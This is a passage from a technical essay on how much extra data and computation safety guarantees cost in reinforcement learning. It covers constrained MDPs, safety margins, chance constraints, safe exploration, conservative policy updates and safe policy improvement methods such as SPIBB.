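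where $V_r(\pi)$ is the expected total reward, $V_c(\pi)$ the expected total damage, and $b$ the limit. Both totals discount the future by $\gamma$, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ each lies between 0 and 100.

What the limit costs the learner depends mainly on the *safety margin*,

$$\zeta = b - \min_{\pi} V_c(\pi),$$

which is the distance between the limit and the damage that the safest available policy does. (Optimization theorists call it the Slater constant.) If the most careful way of running the arm still does expected damage of 2, a limit of 12 leaves a margin of 10, and a limit of 3 leaves a margin of 1.

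### Small violations or none

Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, distinguish two goals. Under *relaxed feasibility*, the learner must return a policy whose reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best permitted policy's and whose damage exceeds the limit by at most $\varepsilon$. *Strict feasibility* keeps the same tolerance on reward but allows no damage above the limit. Both guarantees hold with high probability, so even a strict learner can still fail. They apply only to the final policy, not to the actions the learner tries during training. Those actions do no harm because they take place in a simulator, where the learner can try any action in any state.

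Without any limit, the best methods need a number of samples of order

$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2},$$

where $S$ and $A$ are again the numbers of states and actions. Vaswani and colleagues proved that relaxed feasibility has the same rate. An operator who tolerates small violations therefore gets the limit for free, apart from constants and logarithms. For strict feasibility their algorithm needs samples of order

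$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^5\zeta^2\varepsilon^2},$$

and they proved that, in the worst case, every algorithm needs about that many. Dividing the strict rate by the unconstrained one gives the cost ratio

$$\rho = \frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2\zeta^2}.$$

This is the square of the ratio of the largest possible margin, $1/(1-\gamma)$, to the actual margin. The table gives it for $\gamma = 0.99$ and a small problem with 50 states, 20 actions and $\varepsilon = 1$, leaving out constants and logarithms.

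| Requirement | Safety margin $\zeta$ | Cost ratio | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit, or relaxed | any | 1 | $10^9$ |
| Strict | 100 | 1 | $10^9$ |
| Strict | 10 | 100 | $10^{11}$ |
| Strict | 1 | 10,000 | $10^{13}$ |

A margin of 100 is possible only if the limit is so loose that no policy could break it, so the ratio of 1 in that row describes a limit that has no effect. For the robot arm, tightening the limit from 12 to 3 means learning takes a hundred times as much data. The accuracy $\varepsilon$ cancels out of the ratio, so the limit multiplies the data needed by the same factor at any accuracy, unlike most baseline floors.

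These figures are worst-case orders of magnitude, not forecasts of what a particular project would need. The lower bound comes from a family of environments that Vaswani and colleagues built to be hard. They are identical, except that in each one a different action, in a different state, may keep the agent in a rewarding state slightly longer. That difference is too small to matter for reward alone, but it changes how often the agent can take the rewarding route without breaking the limit, so the learner has to examine every action in every state closely. A factory task with a few obviously dangerous actions could be much easier.

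### Why a narrow margin is expensive

Vaswani and colleagues explain the effect of the margin with a two-action example. In terms of the robot arm, fast work earns 100 in total and exceeds the damage limit by $\zeta$, while slow work earns nothing and stays $\zeta$ below the limit. Because the limit applies to the average, the best policy chooses fast work half the time and earns 50.

Suppose that the learner overestimates the damage from slow work by 0.1 and its other estimates are exact. It will then work slowly more often than it needs to. With a margin of 10, it loses about 0.25 of reward through this error. With a margin of 1, it loses 2.6. With a margin of 0.1, it can never work fast by its estimates, so it loses all 50.

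In general, an error of $\varepsilon'$ in the estimated damage reduces reward by about $\varepsilon'/(4\zeta(1-\gamma))$. To keep the loss near $\varepsilon$, the learner must estimate damage with an error of order $\zeta(1-\gamma)\varepsilon$. For $\zeta = 10$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, that is a tenth of $\varepsilon$, so the estimate must be ten times as precise, which takes a hundred times as much data. A relaxed learner avoids this problem because the same error can result in a slight violation of the safety limit instead of lost reward.

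The algorithm that achieves these rates samples every action in every state equally often and builds a model of the environment from the results. It then sets a limit slightly tighter than the real one for strict feasibility, or slightly looser for relaxed feasibility. To find a policy, it subtracts a penalty for each unit of damage from the reward and computes which policy maximizes the result. It raises the penalty if that policy does more damage than the limit allows and lowers it if the policy does less. After many repetitions, the algorithm returns a random mixture of the policies it has found.

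This method also uses more computation, because it solves a complete unconstrained problem at each repetition, whereas an unconstrained learner solves its model once. In the analysis by Vaswani and colleagues, the number of repetitions is of order $1/((1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^4)$ for relaxed feasibility and $1/((1-\gamma)^6\zeta^4\varepsilon^2)$ for strict feasibility. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\varepsilon = 1$ and a margin $\zeta$ of 10, both come to $10^8$, ignoring constants. With a margin of 1, the strict figure rises to $10^{12}$. Relaxed feasibility therefore needs no extra samples but does need extra computation, at least with this algorithm. One could instead give the estimated model to any standard solver for constrained problems, but the sample bound that Vaswani and colleagues report for that approach is $S$ times larger.

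An operator can also give up some reward instead of collecting more data. Suppose the arm runs its safest policy with probability $\varepsilon/\zeta$ and the best permitted policy the rest of the time. Its expected damage is then at least $\varepsilon$ below the limit, and it loses at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\zeta(1-\gamma)}$$

of reward. So the operator can set a relaxed learner a target of $b-\varepsilon$. Even if the learner overshoots by the full $\varepsilon$, it still respects the real limit. With $\varepsilon = 1$, $\zeta = 10$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the final policy obeys the limit exactly and earns at most 11 less than the best permitted policy, on a scale of 100, for roughly the number of samples that unconstrained learning needs. What the hundredfold increase in data buys is a reduction of that shortfall from 11 to 1. The strict rate is the price of being exactly safe and nearly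 optimal at once.

### Episodes, long-run averages and several limits

A physical arm can reach a state only by acting, which might make learning harder. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, showed that this hardly matters for the final policy. Their learner collects its data in episodes of $H$ steps. Relaxed feasibility takes on the order of $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, which equals the lower bound for learning with no limit at all. Strict feasibility takes on the order of $SAH^5/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$, or $H^2/\zeta^2$ times as many. With 100 steps and a margin $\zeta$ of 10, the factor is again 100. The strict rate also matches the lower bound of Vaswani and colleagues, with $H$ in place of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

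Operators of machines that run continuously care about average performance per step over the long run. For such tasks, Wei, Li and Yang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, found that strict feasibility needs $1/\zeta^2$ times as many samples as relaxed feasibility. Average damage per step lies between 0 and 1, so a margin of 0.1 again means 100 times as many samples. The upper bounds require an extra condition on how much the agent's future rewards and damage can vary. The lower bounds show that no learner can avoid the factor of $1/\zeta^2$, but their dependence on how long a system takes to settle down is proved only for learners that sample every action in every state equally often.

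A real arm would have several limits, perhaps on force, speed and motor temperature. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos, 2025) extends the algorithm of Vaswani and colleagues to $d$ limits. Its sample bound grows in proportion to $d$ for relaxed feasibility and to $d^3$ for strict feasibility. Going from one limit to ten would multiply the strict bound by 1,000, on top of the factor for the margin.

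That increase probably comes more from the method of proof than from the problem. For relaxed feasibility, HasanzadeZonuzy, Bura and colleagues (2020), in *Learning with Safety Constraints*, had proved a bound in which the number of limits appears only inside a logarithm. Their bound grows with $S^2$ instead of $S$, but going from one limit to ten raises it by less than 8% with 100 states, 10 actions, 100 steps per episode and 95% confidence. For strict feasibility, Buckley and colleagues cite an earlier bound that grows only in proportion to $d$ but contains an additional factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the earlier bound equals theirs for ten limits and is smaller for more than ten.

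### Limits on the probability of harm

A limit on expected damage can still allow rare, severe accidents. An arm that does 1 unit of damage in every run has the same average as one that does none in 99 runs and 100 units in the next. To rule out the second arm, an operator can impose a *chance constraint*, which requires total damage to stay below a threshold in, say, 99.5% of runs.

Chance constraints are harder to compute with, because the set of permitted policies loses the simple geometry that makes average limits manageable. They don't necessarily require much more data, however. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, proved upper and lower bounds that both have the order

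$$SA\left(\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2} + \frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\rho_0^2}\right),$$

where $\rho_0$ is a margin measured in probability. The first term is the cost of learning without a limit, and the safety term is added to it. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\rho_0 = 0.01$, the terms are 4 million and 1 million samples for each action in each state, so safety adds 25%. With $\rho_0 = 0.001$ the safety term is 100 million and the ratio rises to 26. But a learner that needs a more accurate estimate of reward pays more only in the first term, so the relative cost of safety shrinks.

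Lu and Yi get an additive cost partly because they use a more lenient standard of comparison. If the operator permits accidents in 5% of runs and $\rho_0$ is one percentage point, the learner only has to match the best policy that has accidents in at most 4%. Any reward that policy gives up by staying within 4% instead of 5% doesn't count against the learner. Under strict feasibility, Vaswani and colleagues compare the learner with the best policy the full limit allows. Lu and Yi warn that the safety terms are not directly comparable.

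Their upper bound also assumes that each action can lead to only a few states, and that the learner has a planner that can solve the resulting optimization problem. They don't show that such a planner would run in a reasonable time, so the learner may need few samples but a lot of computation.

### Staying safe while learning

A learner may try dangerous policies before it settles on a safe one. Liu and colleagues bound the total violation over all episodes, but in their measure an episode well inside the limit offsets one that exceeds it. The operator of a real robot arm may want every policy the learner tries to respect the limit. No learner can achieve this if it starts with no knowledge, so the methods that succeed start from a policy already known to be safe.

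Ni and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, report the best rates for this requirement. The leading method that builds a model of the environment needs samples of order

$$\frac{S^2A}{(1-\gamma)^6\zeta^2\varepsilon^2}.$$

That is $S/(1-\gamma)$ times the strict rate with a simulator, or 5,000 times for 50 states and $\gamma = 0.99$. It is an upper bound, so safe exploration may need much less data.

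Ni and Kamgarpour reduce the learning needed in the real world by moving most of it into simulation, where violations do no harm. The agent trains on many simulated versions of the task, with different friction or joint damping, for instance. It learns a good policy for each representative version and one cautious policy that stays within the safety limit in all of them. On the real machine, it starts with the cautious policy and gradually mixes in the most promising of the others. If the rewards or the damage differ too much from what the simulation predicted, it drops that candidate and tries the next.

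The number of representative versions replaces $SA$ in the resulting sample count. If 20 versions covered a problem with 1,000 state-action combinations, the agent would need one-fiftieth as many real-world samples as the strict simulator rate requires. But one version can represent another only if the two are almost identical. For $\zeta = 10$, $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the permitted difference is on the order of 1 in 100,000, so a task with several continuously varying features could need a huge number of versions. The factor $1/((1-\gamma)^5\zeta^2)$ also remains, and Ni and Kamgarpour proved a matching lower bound.

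*Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-Free RL* (Huang, Yang and Liang, 2022) is therefore a surprising title. In the *reward-free* setting, the agent explores before it knows its task. It then receives a reward function, and possibly a new safety limit, and has to produce a good policy without collecting more data. Huang and colleagues require every exploratory episode to respect a limit on expected damage, and they give the agent a baseline policy whose expected damage is below the limit by a known amount $\kappa$.

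The SWEET algorithm tracks how wrong its damage estimate for each policy could be. It considers only policies that would respect the limit even if the estimate were too low by that amount, and runs the one it is least certain about. Until its model is good enough to confirm that the baseline is safe with some room to spare, it runs only the baseline. SWEET can still learn about policies too dangerous to run all the time by mixing them with the baseline, because a mixture that is mostly baseline can keep the expected damage within the limit. Accidents can therefore still happen under the theorem's guarantee of "zero violations".

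Huang and colleagues scale damage so that an episode's total is at most 1, and write $\Delta$ for the safety margin on that scale. If only the exploration has to be safe, SWEET needs a number of episodes of order

$$\frac{HS^2A}{\Delta^2}\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2} + \frac{1}{\kappa^2}\right).$$

The best unconstrained method for the same setting needs $HS^2A/\varepsilon^2$. With $\kappa = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the baseline's slack raises the total by only 1%. But the factor $1/\Delta^2$ multiplies the total by 100 at a margin of 0.1. If the final policy has to obey a new limit, the bound contains a second such factor, so two margins of 0.1 multiply the total by 10,000.

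The title is accurate only if one treats the margin as a constant, in which case the number of samples grows with the states, actions, episode length and accuracy exactly as it does without a safety rule. On the scale that Huang and colleagues use, the strict-feasibility factor $H^2/\zeta^2$ becomes $1/\Delta^2$, so their result doesn't contradict the lower bound of Vaswani and colleagues. The unconstrained comparison in Huang and colleagues also collects data that must serve any later reward function, which takes about $S$ times as many samples as a single known reward. A developer who already knows the task would therefore see a larger ratio of safe to unconstrained samples. The agent also starts from a known safe policy, which someone else has to find.

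The tax on a safety limit depends on the margin $\zeta$ and on whether the operator insists on exactly zero violations while still demanding nearly the best permitted reward. An operator with a simulator can measure the margin before deciding. Vaswani and colleagues showed that samples of order $SA/((1-\gamma)^3\zeta^2)$ are enough to estimate it to within 20%. For a margin of 10 and $\varepsilon = 1$, that is about 1% of the samples unconstrained learning needs. The operator can then predict whether enforcing the limit strictly would multiply the number of samples needed by a hundred or by ten thousand.

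## The cost of proving that each update is an improvement

A system can stay above its floor and inside its limits and still get worse from one version to the next. When people already rely on a system, its operators often want some assurance that each update is an improvement. Learning algorithms don't provide this by themselves. An agent can estimate the value of every action from a lot of data, switch to the actions with the highest estimates, and perform worse than before.

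The usual cause is that the data come from the wrong states. An agent learns values in the states its current policy visits, but the new policy may visit others, where the estimates rest on little or no data. Sandhu and Parr (2026), in *Approximate Next Policy Sampling*, show this in Four Rooms, a small grid world where the agent starts in the top-left room and must reach a goal in the bottom-right one. When they trained the agent with PPO, a standard algorithm, its value estimates became too high along the left wall, and the policy learned to avoid the bottom-left room. The agent then stopped collecting the data that would have corrected its mistakes there, and its performance collapsed around the 80th round of training. It recovered only by always heading for the top route, even when a stray move had left it close to the bottom one.

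A formula called the *performance difference lemma*, from work by Kakade and Langford in 2002, locates the problem exactly. The *advantage* $A^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the total reward the agent would gain by taking action $a$ once in state $s$ and then going back to its old policy $\pi$. For any new policy $\pi'$,

$$V(\pi') - V(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^{\pi'}}\!\left[A^{\pi}(s,a)\right],$$

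where $V$ is the expected total reward and $d^{\pi'}$ is the share of its time, after discounting, that the new policy spends on each state and action. The agent can estimate the advantages, because they concern the old policy. But the average runs over states that the new policy will visit, and the new policy has not run yet.

### Small mixed steps

In Kakade and Langford's remedy, *conservative policy iteration*, the agent moves only a small part of the way from its current policy $\pi$ to a policy $\hat\pi$ that looks better. At each step, the updated policy acts like $\hat\pi$ with a small probability $\eta$ and like $\pi$ otherwise. Let $\bar{A}$ be the average advantage of $\hat\pi$'s actions in the states that $\pi$ visits, where the agent has data. The guarantee then follows from the lemma in three steps.

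1. If the updated policy visited the same states as the old one, it would gain $\eta\bar{A}/(1-\gamma)$, since only a fraction $\eta$ of its actions change.
2. It does not visit quite the same states. The chance that it has departed from the old policy within $t$ steps is at most $\eta t$, which averages out to $\eta\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ over the discounted future.
3. After a departure the agent may be in unfamiliar states. With rewards between 0 and 1, no advantage is larger than $1/(1-\gamma)$, and again only a fraction $\eta$ of the actions there are new. The worst case is that the agent expected the largest possible gain and suffers the largest possible loss, which doubles the error.

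Together these give

$$V(\text{new}) - V(\pi) \;\ge\; \frac{\eta}{1-\gamma}\left(\bar{A} - \frac{2\gamma\eta}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right).$$

The gain grows with $\eta$ and the penalty with $\eta^2$, so a small enough step is always an improvement if $\bar{A}$ is positive. Errors in estimating the advantages reduce $\bar{A}$ and further shrink the permitted step.

The bound is highest at a very small step size, $\eta = (1-\gamma)^2\bar{A}/(4\gamma)$, where it guarantees a gain of $(1-\gamma)\bar{A}^2/(8\gamma)$. The table gives this step size and the guaranteed gain for $\gamma = 0.99$, with total reward on a scale from 0 to 100.

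| Average advantage $\bar{A}$ | Best step $\eta$ | Guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (the maximum) | 0.25% | 12.6 |
| 10 | 0.025% | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.0025% | 0.0013 |

Sandhu and Parr put the limit on the largest change in the policy in any state at under a quarter of a percent. That corresponds to the best step in the first row, where the agent still has almost everything to gain. A step twice that size is no longer guaranteed to improve the policy. Once $\bar{A}$ has fallen to 1, the agent would need about 800 updates to be sure of gaining one point, and each update needs advantage estimates for a slightly different policy. When the advantage shrinks tenfold, the guaranteed gain shrinks a hundredfold, so guaranteeing a given gain takes the most updates late in training, when only small improvements are left.

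Proving that each update is an improvement takes extra data and computation because it means assuming the worst about every state the agent doesn't know. If the agent's estimates happen to be accurate in the states the new policy will visit, a large step would be safe, and Sandhu and Parr point out that small steps then waste data and computation.

The same pattern appears when the agent adjusts the parameters of a neural network directly. In *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients*, Papini, Pirotta and Restelli (2019) guarantee with high probability that no update lowers performance. They do this by choosing the step size and the batch size at each update, where engineers usually fix both by hand. The batch size is the number of trials from which the agent estimates the direction of improvement. The noise in that estimate shrinks with the square root of the batch size, so when the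 slope towards better performance becomes ten times gentler, the agent needs about a hundred times as many trials to be equally sure that it is moving towards better performance.

### What TRPO and PPO gave up

Two of the best-known descendants of conservative policy iteration are trust region policy optimization (TRPO, 2015) and proximal policy optimization (PPO, 2017). The derivation of TRPO starts from Kakade and Langford's result. PPO is designed to have a similar effect to TRPO with less computation. For each action in the data, it computes the ratio of the new policy's probability to the old policy's. Once that ratio has moved from 1 by more than a set amount, often 10% or 20%, moving it further does not improve the training objective.

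Neither TRPO nor PPO takes steps small enough for the theorem to guarantee improvement. Engstrom and colleagues (2020) found that both kept the average KL divergence between successive policies at around 0.05, which Sandhu and Parr call at least 20 times too large. The factor seems to come from dividing 0.05 by the limit of 0.0025 (0.25 percentage points), although 0.05 is a KL divergence and the limit is a difference in probability. In a state where the old policy chooses evenly between two actions, a KL divergence of 0.05 means shifting the probabilities by about 15 percentage points, which is 60 times the limit. Muesli, a later algorithm, favours policies that differ from the old one by at most 46 percentage points.

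So engineers took small steps, as the theorem advises, but not small enough for its guarantee to hold. PPO became a standard tool, including for training language models. This is some evidence that developers will forgo a formal guarantee when a heuristic version works, but it doesn't show how much more data, compute or time the guarantee would have required. The ratio of step sizes is not the ratio of data needed, because an agent that changes its policy very slowly can reuse much of its old data, and because the larger steps sometimes fail, as they did in Four Rooms.

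### Proving improvement from recorded data

Often the agent cannot experiment, and the operator has only records of what the current policy did. Researchers call the task of finding a reliably better policy from such records *safe policy improvement*.

One approach, *high-confidence policy improvement*, uses records of the old policy's actions to estimate how much reward a new policy would earn. It weights the reward from each recorded sequence of actions by the probability of that sequence under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, then averages the results. The operator adopts the new policy only if a cautious lower limit on that estimate is high enough. Long sequences make the weights erratic. For example, if the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take each of ten recorded actions, that sequence gets a weight of 1,024. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet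 des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, cite a proof that the amount of data such methods need grows exponentially with the length of the task.

Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, generalized the idea to any unwanted behaviour that a user can measure. A *Seldonian algorithm*, which they named after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, takes data $D$ and returns a solution $a(D)$ such that

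$$\Pr\big(g(a(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1-\delta,$$

where the user picks $g$ so that a positive value means too much of the behaviour. The designer of the algorithm has to make sure that this holds, so a doctor or a bank can use it without being an expert in statistics. When the data cannot support a change, the algorithm keeps the existing policy.

Thomas and colleagues tried this on a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The policy set the dose of insulin before each meal, and $g$ was the increase in dangerously low blood sugar compared with the initial treatment. A similar algorithm without the test changed the treatment in every trial and often made low blood sugar more common, even though its reward function penalized it. The Seldonian algorithm never made low blood sugar more common in 200 trials. It could safely improve the treatment with three to six months of data, or roughly 90 to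 180 data points at one per day. The guarantee therefore delayed improvement by a few months, which Thomas and colleagues consider very reasonable. The delay is this short partly because the algorithm tests a single number for the whole policy.

Certifying a policy state by state takes far more. The method of Laroche and colleagues, SPIBB ("safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping"), builds a model of the environment from the records and counts how often each action occurs in each state. Where the count reaches a threshold $N$, the agent may change its behaviour to whatever the model recommends. Everywhere else it copies the baseline. To guarantee, with probability $1-\delta$, that the new policy is at most $\tau$ worse than the baseline, it is enough to set

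$$N = \frac{32\,V_{\max}^2}{\tau^2(1-\gamma)^2}\,\ln\frac{2SA\,2^{S}}{\delta},$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the largest total reward possible and $S$ and $A$ again count the states and actions.

In a small problem with 100 states, 4 actions, $\gamma = 0.95$, $V_{\max} = 1$, a tolerance of 0.1 and $\delta = 0.1$, the threshold is 100 million samples for each state and action that the agent is to treat differently. In *More for Less*, Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023) reduced it to 21 million. The $2^S$ in the formula allows for actions that can lead to any state. Wienhöft and colleagues proved that one can treat each such action as a chain of two-way branches (to state 1 or not, then to state 2 or not, and so on), each of which is much easier to estimate. The threshold then grows with the logarithm of the number of states instead of in proportion to it. They still describe the numbers as infeasible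 in practice.

These figures depend on the scale of the rewards. Setting $V_{\max}$ to 1 means that all future rewards add up to at most 1, so the tolerance of 0.1 is 10% of the highest possible total. If each reward could be as high as 1, the total could reach 20, and the same tolerance would be only 0.5% of it. The thresholds would then be 400 times higher, at 40 billion and 8.4 billion.

### How much of the requirement is real

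A threshold of 100 million suggests an enormous tax, but the right comparison is with what unconstrained learning needs in the same units. What follows is an original calculation, not a published result. Vaswani and colleagues gave the best possible rate for learning without a limit as $1/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$ samples for each state and action, with single rewards of up to 1. A tolerance of 0.1 on a scale of 1 corresponds to $\varepsilon = 2$ on a scale of 20, so the rate comes to

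$$\frac{1}{0.05^3 \times 2^2} = 2{,}000$$

samples, leaving out constants and logarithms. SPIBB's threshold is 50,000 times as high, and the tighter one about 10,000 times.

The factor of 50,000 is the product of a constant (32), an extra power of the horizon (20) and a logarithm (78), none of which has much to do with safety. Laroche and colleagues quote a formula for ordinary learning, proved in the same style, that also contains the horizon factor and the logarithm. For this problem, it requires 25 million samples of every action in every state. With that much data, the policy that looks best in the model is within 0.1 of the true optimum, and therefore at most 0.1 worse than the baseline, since the baseline cannot beat the optimum. SPIBB's threshold, derived by a similar proof, is only four times as high, and SPIBB has to meet it only where it departs from the baseline.

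The same argument limits how many samples safe improvement can require. Any method that guarantees a result at most $\tau$ below the optimum also guarantees one at most $\tau$ below the baseline. So if the data cover all states and actions evenly, safe improvement needs no more samples than the best methods for ordinary learning, which need 2,000 times some constants and logarithms. Even if these factors raise the figure a hundredfold, to 200,000, SPIBB's threshold is still 500 times higher, so almost all of the gap comes from looseness in the proof.

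Bastani, Bastani and Chen's *A Hierarchy of Policy Learning Problems* (2026) proves a similar ordering for one-step decisions, such as whether to treat a patient. Finding a policy that demonstrably beats treating everyone or no one never takes more data than finding the demonstrably best policy, and can take less. Finding the best policy requires determining the right treatment even for patients to whom it makes hardly any difference, while finding an improved policy does not.

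Experiments also suggest that the thresholds are much too high. *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (Scholl, Dietrich et al., 2022) tested several methods on Wet Chicken, a task with 25 states and 5 actions in which a paddler earns more the closer the boat drifts to a waterfall but has to start again after going over it. One of the methods, DUIPI, estimates how uncertain each action's value is and lowers the value accordingly. With 500,000 recorded steps, or 4,000 per state and action on average, its policies earned 37.7 in the worst 1% of runs, against the baseline's 29.5, and the method had certified at least 37.2. DUIPI's certificates are not proofs, because they ignore correlations between its estimates and assume that the estimates follow a normal distribution. But they held in all 10,000 runs, with thousands of samples per state and action rather than the millions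 that the SPIBB formula requires.

Some of the data requirement is real, however, and part of it comes from limited coverage. If the baseline takes an action in 1% of its visits to a state, 2,000 samples of that action require 200,000 visits, and an operator with a fixed set of records cannot collect more. The rest comes from the certificate itself. An unconstrained learner has the same gaps in its data, but it can act on two samples, and its guess will often be right. A competitor who drops the rule avoids collecting the additional samples needed to turn a good guess into a proof. In this example, that is probably some thousands of samples for each change in behaviour, far fewer than 100 million.

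### Thresholds set by hand

Researchers who use SPIBB avoid the problem by ignoring the formula and trying several values of the threshold $N$. In the results that Laroche and colleagues highlight, $N$ is 20 or less. On Wet Chicken, Scholl and colleagues found that 7 worked best, whereas the guarantee would require about 2.07 million visits per state and action. (They give 1,832,114, which is what the formula yields with $\delta = 0.95$ instead of the intended 0.05.) Even with that many visits, the policy would be guaranteed only to score no more than 8 points below the baseline, which scored 29.8, while acting at random scores 20.7.

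With a threshold of 20, the formal guarantee is too loose to rule anything out. In a grid world with 25 states and 4 actions, it guarantees that the new policy is at most about 126 worse than the baseline, but no policy there can earn more than 1 in total. Copying the baseline wherever data are scarce is therefore only a rule of thumb, and the experiments test how well it works.

Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 random sets of records from a grid world, with a baseline that earned 0.4 and an optimum of 0.6. Ordinary learning from the records beat the baseline on average but quite often produced catastrophic policies. In the worst 1% of runs, it did worse than the baseline even with some very large sets, because the baseline took certain actions so rarely that they appeared only once or twice, and a lucky outcome made them look excellent. A variant of SPIBB (Safe Policy Improvement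 with Baseline Bootstrapping) stayed above the baseline in the worst 1% of runs and was also among the best methods on average. In a helicopter navigation task with a neural network, ordinary learning produced policies significantly worse than the baseline even on average, while SPIBB improved on the baseline.

On these tasks the cost ratio against ordinary learning is below 1, since the cautious agent gets a better policy from the same data. But ordinary learning is a weak competitor when the data are fixed. A method called RaMDP, which subtracts a penalty from the reward of rarely tried actions, matched the SPIBB variant's average in the grid world when its penalty was set just right, although it failed badly in some runs with little data. Scholl and colleagues likewise found on their two benchmarks that methods that penalize uncertain actions had the best averages, while methods that restrict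 the policy usually had the best worst cases, particularly with little data. Compared with the strongest alternative, then, the cautious agent gives up a little average performance for better protection against very bad results.

How much that protection helps depends on the baseline. In randomly generated problems with 50 states, Laroche and colleagues varied the baseline from nearly random to nearly optimal. When the baseline was poor, ordinary learning was better and safer than SPIBB on small data sets, because almost any change was an improvement and SPIBB kept the baseline's bad behavior. When the baseline was good, every method except the SPIBB variants fell well below it in the worst 1% of runs.

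The tighter bound of Wienhöft and colleagues also helps in practice. They ran SPIBB with a threshold set by hand, calculated the loss that the old formula certifies at that setting, and used their own formula to find the lower threshold that certifies the same loss. With the lower threshold, the agent in the 25-state grid world needed about half as much data to begin improving on the baseline. The old threshold had therefore delayed useful changes, but the certified loss was still too large to be a meaningful guarantee.

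Even within this literature, versions without a guarantee tend to perform better. The SPIBB variant that did best in Laroche and colleagues' experiments can lower the probability of a rare action but not raise it. It has no proof of safety, yet it was safer in most of those experiments than the variant that has one. Proofs can also be wrong. Nadjahi and colleagues (2019) presented a refinement, Soft-SPIBB, as provably safe, but Scholl and colleagues showed that the proof depends on an assumption that fails in some environments whatever the discount factor. Scholl and colleagues then changed the algorithm so that a valid proof applied, and the new version performed slightly worse than the original.

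The researchers did not count what it takes to set the threshold by hand. They could try many values because they could test each resulting policy in the true environment. An operator with only old records cannot do that, and testing policies on the real system to find a safe threshold would mean running the unsafe policies too.

### Cheaper ways to be careful

Using what the operator already knows can reduce the data needed. On an icy floor, for example, the chance of slipping may be the same everywhere, so a slip in one place is evidence about all the others. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) extends SPIBB to pool the records of all actions that share the same unknown probabilities. This reduced the data needed by more than a factor of 100 in the grid world and in a game of rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent.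 A second technique, which discards actions that cannot be part of the best policy whatever the probabilities are, saved about as much data in some other tasks.

With pooling, a wrong estimate affects many states at once. In three of the tasks, the worst runs fell below the baseline, and further than with standard SPIBB. These losses were within the theoretical limit, but in one task, with a threshold of 200, that limit was about 2,895. Raising the threshold reduced the problem and preserved most of the saving. Engelen and colleagues also tried a more exact way of discarding actions, which needs computation but no data. One solver took six hours to establish that a single action in a single state could not be discarded, and another had no answer after twelve.

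Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, shift the cost from training to use. Their method starts from a safe policy $\pi_0$ and a new policy $\pi$ that may have come from any kind of training. It builds a compromise that chooses action $a$ in situation $x$ with a probability proportional to

$$\min\big(\pi(a \mid x),\; \beta\,\pi_0(a \mid x)\big).$$

As $\beta$ goes from very small to very large, this changes from the safe policy to the new policy. The operator sets an acceptable level of risk, such as at most 20% of actions breaking a rule. The method reweights records from the safe policy to estimate the risk at each value of $\beta$, adds a margin for the unknown next case, and raises $\beta$ until the estimate reaches the limit.

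To act, the system draws a proposed action from one of the two policies and accepts or rejects it at random, with odds that produce the compromise. If the cap leaves half of the new policy's probability in place, the system needs an average of two draws from the new policy for each one it accepts. That roughly doubles the computation for each action for as long as the system runs. In return, the operator can change the acceptable risk without retraining.

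Prinster and colleagues used the method to choose training examples for three prediction tasks. It kept rule-breaking at the 20% they had set, and in some cases the resulting model made smaller errors than one trained without the limit. They also used it with a small language model that searched for sequences resembling proteins. Without a limit, over 80% of the model's proposals soon became unusable. Loose limits, which allowed more than 60% of proposals to be unusable, gave slightly better results than no limit, probably because the model wasted fewer trials. The guarantee holds only on average over cases, and it includes an error term that depends on how much the choice of $\beta$ would change if one data point were different. The exact weights take too much computation, so the experiments used approximations.

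To address the lack of data in Four Rooms, Sandhu and Parr propose that the agent collect data from the states its next policy will visit before it commits to that policy. Their version of PPO, called SV-PPO, keeps two policies. The *target policy* stays fixed while the agent learns its value. A separate *behaviour policy* collects the data and shifts a little each round towards the states the next target will visit. When the value estimates stop changing much, the behaviour policy becomes the new target. In Four Rooms, the first target policy stayed in place for 30 rounds, and the agent went on to find the best route.

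The method needs no additional samples, only some extra computation to correct for the difference between the two policies. Sandhu and Parr tested it on 16 Atari games and 12 simulated control tasks from the Brax suite. One version changed its target every ninth round on Atari and every eighth on Brax. The other waited for the estimates to settle, up to a maximum number of rounds. The scores are percentages of what PPO achieved with the same number of samples.

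| Tasks | Version | Median score | Mean score | Size of target updates, relative to PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari | fixed interval | 104% | 133% | 6.1× |
| Atari | waits for estimates | 105% | 113% | 2.0× |
| Brax | fixed interval | 97% | 93% | 14.9× |
| Brax | waits for estimates | 100% | 103% | 1.1× |

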